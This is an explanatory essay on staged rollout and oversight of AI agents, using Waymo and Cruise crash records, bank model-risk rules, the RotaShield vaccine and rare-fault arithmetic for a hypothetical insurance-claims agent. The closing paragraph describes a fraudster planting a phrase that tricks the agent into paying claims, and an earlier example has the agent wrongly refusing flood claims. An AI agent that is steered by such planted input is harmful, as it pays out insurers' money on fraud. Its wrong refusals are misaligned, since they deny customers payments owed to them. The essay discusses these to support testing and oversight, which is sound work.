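In newer figures, Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that the federal government requires, and outside researchers can repeat the analysis.

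In October 2023, neither Cruise nor Waymo had a serious-injury record that could justify its expansion or rule it out. Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles and Waymo about 7 million. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so they would have had about one over Cruise's distance and one or two over Waymo's. At that rate, a company needs about 14 million miles without a serious crash before it can be 95% confident of beating human drivers.

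Waymo and Cruise differed in how quickly they expanded to new cities and in how open the DMV thought they were after an accident. Two companies are too few to prove that slow growth protected Waymo, which may just have had better cars. But Cruise was starting in several cities at once when the DMV lost confidence in it, and it had to stop in all of them.

Crash rates still can't be compared across self-driving car companies. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, but federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. IIHS concludes that the data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

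Waymo was gradually opening its driverless robotaxi service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas in all.

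Freeways were a separate stage, and Waymo has failed there twice. It began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In May 2026, after incidents in construction zones, California restricted the service and Waymo paused it nationwide. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near San Francisco, and in a separate incident a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. On November 11 the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo again stopped all freeway rides, which it had been offering in five of its 13 operating areas by its own count (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

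Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the latest incidents and no car collided with anything. Passengers still take more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, so the stages contained the problem. The weak point was the restart, when Waymo evidently thought its changes were sufficient but its cars kept entering construction zones. The 271 million miles were little help, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. An insurer that pauses its agent over wrongly refused flood claims should likewise restart it only after testing it on flood claims, however good its overall record is.

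Driverless cars are in one respect easier to oversee than office agents, because other people see a crash, the law requires the company to report it, and a regulator can take away the permit. With an AI agent that handles insurance claims, the insurer's own board has to find the mistakes and stop the system.

### Bank rules for checking models

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose in a bad month. In April 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on these models, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It asked banks to keep a list of their models and to have each one tested by people who had not built it, normally before relying on it. Once a model was in use, the bank was to keep comparing its predictions with what happened. If the testers found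 serious problems, the bank was not to use the model, or to use it only under tight restrictions.

Not every bank followed the spirit of the rules. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's investment office adopted a new model, approved by the bank's reviewers, that roughly halved its measured trading risk and so brought it back within its limits. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made markets look less volatile than they were. The office's trades, which became known by a trader's nickname, the London Whale, later lost more than $6 billion. The model didn't cause the trades, but it hid how risky they were. JPMorgan's own inquiry concluded that the review of the model had not been rigorous enough.

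The reviewers checked the model while the investment office badly wanted the lower number. Formal independence is not enough if the people who want the launch can press reviewers for a quick answer.

There is little public evidence on how long such reviews delay a model or how many losses they prevent, and banks rarely publish models they rejected. Regulators have now relaxed the rules, which suggests they found them heavier than necessary for many banks. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the new approach risk-based, meaning that a bank should check its most important models most closely. RegReport's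 *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still object if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, according to KPMG.

The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, according to *SR 26-2 Is Here* (2026), a post on the blog My Daily Executive. That fits KPMG's account that the agencies plan to ask the public for information about both. A large bank therefore has federal guidance on testing a credit-scoring formula, but for now apparently none of this kind on testing an AI agent that could act on the score.

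The old rules only partly suit AI. A credit model gives a number, which the bank can check after two years, once it knows who repaid. An agent that writes to customers, moves money and changes records has many kinds of output, and few of them can be checked against a later result. The list of models and the independent tester carry over well, since neither depends on the kind of system.

### Faults too rare for a pilot to find

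In all four fields, the early stages catch common faults and miss rare ones, for a simple arithmetical reason. If a fault strikes at random in a share p of uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault occurs on average once in 10,000 uses, there is a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 uses. The number of uses needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the fault's probability per use, which here is about 30,000.

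Suppose the insurer's agent handles 50 claims a day for a month, then 200 a day for a month, then 1,000 a day for a month, with 20 working days in each month. The table gives the chance that a fault has occurred at least once by the end of each stage.

| Claims handled so far | Fault in 1 of 100 | 1 of 1,000 | 1 of 10,000 | 1 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (after a month at 50 a day) | Over 99% | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
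| 5,000 (after a month at 200 a day) | Over 99% | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 25,000 (after a month at 1,000 a day) | Over 99% | Over 99% | 92% | 22% |

A fault that affects one claim in 100 would almost certainly show up in the first month, but one that affects one in 10,000 probably would not. At the full 2,000 claims a day, the rarer fault would occur about once a week. Staying in the first stage long enough to be confident of seeing it would be impractical, because that takes about 30,000 claims, or 600 working days at 50 claims a day.

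These chances cover whether the fault happens, but staff must also notice it. If they would recognize only three in ten cases, the insurer needs about 100,000 claims for a 95% chance of catching one.

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhea in infants. In its trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with one of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants. The difference could easily have been chance. US regulators approved the vaccine in August 1998. Less than a year later, after hundreds of thousands of infants had received it, reports of the blockage led health officials to suspend its use, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Later estimates put the added risk at roughly one in 10,000.

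Demanding certainty about a rare harm can do more damage than the harm itself. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each on more than 60,000 infants, enough to look for a risk the size of RotaShield's, but the first of the two did not reach American children until 2006. Rotavirus was killing more than 400,000 young children a year, nearly all of them in poor countries, where RotaShield would probably have prevented far more deaths than it caused.

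An insurer can find rare faults sooner by testing the agent under the conditions that produce them than by waiting for them to appear. Suppose two insurers share the cost in one of every 1,000 claims, and the agent mishandles one in ten of those. The fault then occurs in one of every 10,000 claims overall. If the insurer picks 30 shared claims from its archive and runs the agent on them, it has about a 96% chance of seeing the fault. It would need about 30,000 randomly chosen claims for a similar chance. Waymo could similarly send cars through hundreds of staged roadworks with a specialist at the wheel. This method finds only the rare faults that people think to test for. For the others, the insurer depends on permission limits and on continuing to check after full release.

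### What is different about AI

**The system changes after it passes.** A drug is the same molecule in phase 1 and in the pharmacy, so earlier evidence about it still applies. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from older versions' miles. The insurer's agent can change without the insurer deciding to change it, because the supplier may replace the model behind it. After an update, the 25,000 claims the agent handled in its three stages are evidence about a version no longer in use.

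The insurer can ask for a contract that fixes the version and gives notice of changes, though a vendor will eventually retire old models. Sending each new version through all three stages would take three months, by which time the next might be ready. It would be quicker to run the new version overnight on 1,000 past claims and review only those where it disagrees with the old one. If the two disagree on 3% of the claims, a reviewer who spends six minutes on each needs three hours. The new version can then start as a canary on 50 live claims a day. The overnight comparison would miss any mistake that both versions make, so the random rechecks have to continue.

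**Agents meet situations that no stage included.** As Waymo has spread to more cities, its cars have kept running into situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). An office agent meets fewer physical surprises but has more freedom, since it chooses its own steps and reads whatever customers send. A trial in a dry summer gives almost no evidence of how the agent will handle claims from a winter storm, however many claims the trial covers, because the faults those claims would expose had no chance to appear. The insurer can start small with each new kind of claim, as Waymo does with each new city.

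**One fault can appear everywhere at once.** If one of 20 claims handlers misreads a clause about burst pipes, about a twentieth of those claims go wrong, and a colleague may well notice the difference. If an AI agent handling all the claims misreads it, every such claim goes wrong in the same way, with no differing decisions to reveal the error. Cruise had to recall all 950 cars after one accident because they all ran the same software. Companies that rent the same model also share its faults, and a bad update from the supplier could reach all of them on the same day, even if each had planned a staged rollout. An insurer that keeps a tenth of its claims with staff or on the previous version can compare the decisions and has a fallback if the new version fails.

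The calculation for rare faults assumes that they occur at random. Nobody seeks out the infants most at risk of a bowel condition, but a fraudster who learns that a certain phrase makes the agent pay will put it in every claim. A fault that ordinary customers would trigger once in 10,000 claims then occurs every time he submits one, and he may wait to use it until the insurer has raised the agent's limits. Even a large pilot with no faults doesn't protect against this. The insurer needs people to try to trick the agent before each increase in its limits, and a cap on total payments that holds even if the agent is tricked.
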